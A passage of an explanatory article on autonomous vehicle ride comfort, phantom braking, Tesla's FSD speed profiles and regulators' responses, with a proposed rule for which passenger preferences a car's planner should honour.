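A heavier comfort weight would do little to make a shutdown more comfortable, because the planner no longer controls the car's motion. The remedy is a gentler backup system, which Mo's simulated car also needed.

False detections are more complicated. Suppose the software thinks there is a chance $p$ that an object ahead is real. If a collision costs $C$ and a hard stop costs $B$, braking is worthwhile whenever

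$$p\,C > B, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{B}{C}.$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a hard stop, the car should brake hard whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. A planner with the right weights could therefore brake for hundreds of phantom objects for every real one. Doubling the comfort weight would only raise the threshold to 0.2%. Better sensing would prevent many more of these unnecessary hard stops, as would slowing gently while the software is unsure.

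The calculation also depends on what $B$ includes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. With a motorcycle close behind, $B$ for a hard stop might be ten times as large, which would raise the threshold from 0.1% to 1%. A car whose objective counts only the passenger's discomfort in $B$ will brake too readily when a motorcycle is close behind.

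Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA later closed the case because it was satisfied with the software update. Zoox says it fixed the defect, but its test drivers said in July 2026 that its Highlanders were still braking too hard. Both could be true if the recall addressed only one cause of hard braking.

Hard braking can also be the right choice. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports Waymo's claim that the car braked sooner than a human driver probably would have. A lower rate of hard stops is therefore a poor target by itself, because an operator could meet it by making its cars slower to react to children.

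### Riders' complaints, and riders who fall asleep

Paying passengers report abrupt stops too. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions that some Waymo, Zoox and Tesla riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. When Tesla's service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, early riders posted videos of cars exceeding the speed limit and of one straying into the wrong lane. Engadget's *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* suggests that the cars may have been speeding to keep up with traffic. People rarely post videos of uneventful rides, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often.

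Other riders are relaxed enough to fall asleep. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there. Waymo's remote staff try to wake the passenger through the car's speakers and call 911 if nobody answers. Only about 3% of the calls ended with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

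Sleeping passengers are weak evidence of a comfortable ride. A terrified passenger probably wouldn't nod off, and a car that jolted at every junction would wake people up, but many of these passengers may have been drunk or exhausted before they got in. Ditto Kasendar, a 30-year-old designer, fell asleep on a six-minute trip home from a late-night birthday party, and firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip ended. Drowsiness can also be a symptom of motion sickness. The calls count only people whom the remote staff couldn't wake, so they leave out everyone who dozed and woke up normally, the group that would be most informative about comfort.

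Kasendar takes Waymo four or five times a week and says it feels safer than riding with a human driver because he knows what will happen. The older passengers in Delft also valued predictability.

Vomiting is just as ambiguous. It happens often enough that a company that looks after Waymo's cars in Miami mentions it in a job advertisement for cleaners, but alcohol may explain much of it. The operators could check this by comparing cleaning records with the motion of each ride. If vomiting were more common after winding routes than after straighter ones at the same time of night, motion sickness would be a likely cause.

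### The missing figures on ride quality

Robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies, and official records are also incomplete. For example, Zoox's reports to OSHA cover only employees, so they would not include a paying passenger who strained her neck in the same kind of stop.

Crash statistics don't supply the missing evidence about passenger discomfort. In a study of robotaxi crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers classed a crash as not reportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes reportable. This filter is sensible for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, who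 seldom report minor bumps, but it discards some evidence of discomfort. Hard stops without a crash never enter the data.

Calculating rates also requires mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Even if every company published its mileage, outsiders would still need to see the objective and the car's logs to tell whether a rough stop came from a low comfort weight, a phantom obstacle or a shutdown.

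### Tesla's named driving styles

Waymo and Zoox don't appear to offer riders a choice of driving style. The in-car controls that TTNews describes are for calling support or an ambulance. Tesla does offer a choice in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the person behind the wheel watches the road and remains responsible. The current manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles:

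| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with as few lane changes as possible |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes still |

The car also factors in the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles and records from other Teslas. It saves the profile for the next drive.

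These descriptions cover only speed and lanes, not braking, jerk or motion sickness, so a driver who gets carsick has no direct way to ask for gentler cornering at the same speed. According to InsideEVs, an earlier set of profiles (Chill, Average and Assertive) also changed the following distance.

An earlier version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* gave drivers finer control over speed by letting them choose how far above the speed limit, as a percentage, the car could go. Tesla removed that setting in October 2025 with version 14. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates the Sloth and Mad Max speed profiles to the same month.

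The profile names don't guarantee consistent driving. Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* reports that the profiles change from one update to the next. Some owners find Standard too fast, while the site filmed Mad Max doing 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. The article's writer, who lets the software drive for over 72% of his miles, changes profile constantly. This is some evidence that people will use such settings, which the robotaxi interviews left in doubt, but he is an enthusiast and can switch profiles with a thumb-operated scroll wheel.

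### Learning "implied preferences"

In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called a maximum-speed setting "an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that does more harm than good. He said Tesla was working instead on "better learning of user's implied preferences". EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, reported in its post *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* that Elon Musk had said in July that a coming version of FSD would remember when drivers intervened and adapt to them.

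This is an attempt to learn unstated preferences from a very large number of cars, but interventions are hard to interpret. An owner in Australia replied to Elluswamy that he mostly takes over because the car has the wrong speed limit. Another driver might brake at the same place because the bend feels unpleasant, and a third because a police car is often parked there. Software that recorded all three as a preference for slower driving would make the mistake described earlier, in which inverse reinforcement learning misinterprets surprise as impatience. The Australian owner needs the car to have the correct speed limit, and a more timid car would serve him badly wherever the limit was already right.

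In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket*, Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car site Electrek, reports that his car, set to Standard, reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec less than two minutes after he switched the system on. With the old setting, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit. He now uses the system less on ordinary roads. A measure based on repeat use would reflect his dissatisfaction but not show whether the cause was speed or, say, braking.

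### What regulators have done

The rolling stop was the first of these features to cause problems. In the Average and Assertive profiles, it let a Tesla roll through stop signs at some junctions at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update.

An objective that counts only time and comfort would favour rolling stops because they are quicker and smoother than full stops. Slowing from 15 m/s to 2.5 m/s at a steady 1.2 m/s² adds 15 units of squared acceleration over time, compared with 18 for a full stop, and speeding up again at the same rate saves another 3. Only a term or limit for the law or for pedestrians would count against a rolling stop.

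Steady speeding is similar. At a constant 78 km/h on a straight road, acceleration and jerk are zero, so neither term objects.

NHTSA at first responded more mildly to Mad Max, asking Tesla for information in October 2025 after drivers said on social media that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. In a statement carried by Claims Journal (2025), it added, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible." Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. The investigation's opening document complicates the claim that the driver is fully responsible, because NHTSA planned to assess whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond when the system did something unexpected.

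That statement can't resolve the question for robotaxis, because their passengers aren't supervising. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

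European authorities disagree about Tesla's driver-assistance system. A Flemish minister approved it for public roads and praised its "defensive driving style" (*Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla disables the feature that lets it break speed limits (*La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla*, newmobility.news, 2026). In September a Belgian road-safety group reported that, in its own tests around Brussels, the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where that is illegal (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, 2026). A car can keep long gaps and brake early but still drive too fast past a school, so "defensive" is too vague a basis for approving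 a system.

### Which wishes a car should refuse

Lambert argues that whoever is responsible for the car's speed should be able to set it, and he accepts that the ticket is his to pay. He also says that a preset can't account for local policing or a driver's tolerance for risk. Strict caps can also annoy other drivers. When an update stopped the Hurry profile from going more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways, a reviewer for Teslarati found that his car routinely held up traffic.

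But the person who chooses the speed doesn't bear all the risk. Suppose a child steps into the road just far enough ahead for a car doing 50 km/h to stop. With the same braking, a car that started at 78 km/h would reach the child at $\sqrt{78^2 - 50^2} \approx 60$ km/h, and one that started at 65 km/h, the speed Lambert would have chosen, would reach the child at about 42 km/h. Driving at 65 instead of 50 saves the people in the car about 17 seconds per kilometre. The child hasn't agreed to take on more risk to save them that time, and a fine paid afterwards wouldn't undo a collision.

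One reasonable rule is to ask who bears the cost of a preference:

| The passenger wants | Who else it affects | What the objective should do |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler braking in ordinary traffic | Hardly anyone | Change the comfort weight |
| A longer gap to the car ahead | Drivers behind, slightly | Allow it |
| A speed somewhat below the limit | Drivers behind | Allow it unless it obstructs traffic |
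| More lane changes | Drivers in the next lane | Allow it only with a fixed minimum gap |
| Rolling stops, close passes of cyclists, speeding near schools | People outside the car, who may be badly hurt | Refuse |
| No hard braking, whatever happens | Whoever is in front | Refuse |

A passenger's choice would change the weights but not the hard constraints. Martinez-Baselga's system works roughly this way, since the passenger can't reduce its penalty for serious collision risks. Tesla's doesn't seem to, because choosing a more assertive profile also raises the maximum speed, according to its release notes as copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*.

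The rule supports some of what Tesla owners are asking for. A cap that can only lower the car's speed poses little risk to others, and it would have prevented Lambert's ticket. The old setting is harder to defend because it also let drivers ask the car to speed.

Fixed limits also have a weakness, because traffic law is an imperfect proxy for safety. A car that keeps to 50 km/h while everyone around it does 60 may provoke risky overtaking. If some tolerance is justified, a regulator could set and publish it for particular roads, so that it would apply to every car, however rushed its passenger was.

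The last row of the table is the hardest on the passenger, as the case of the test driver who lost 175 days of work shows. But the planner can slow the car down before an emergency begins. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, a car doing 50 km/h must brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time, while a car doing 30 km/h needs only 2.3 m/s². Over a hundred metres of road outside a school, the lower speed adds about five seconds to the trip.
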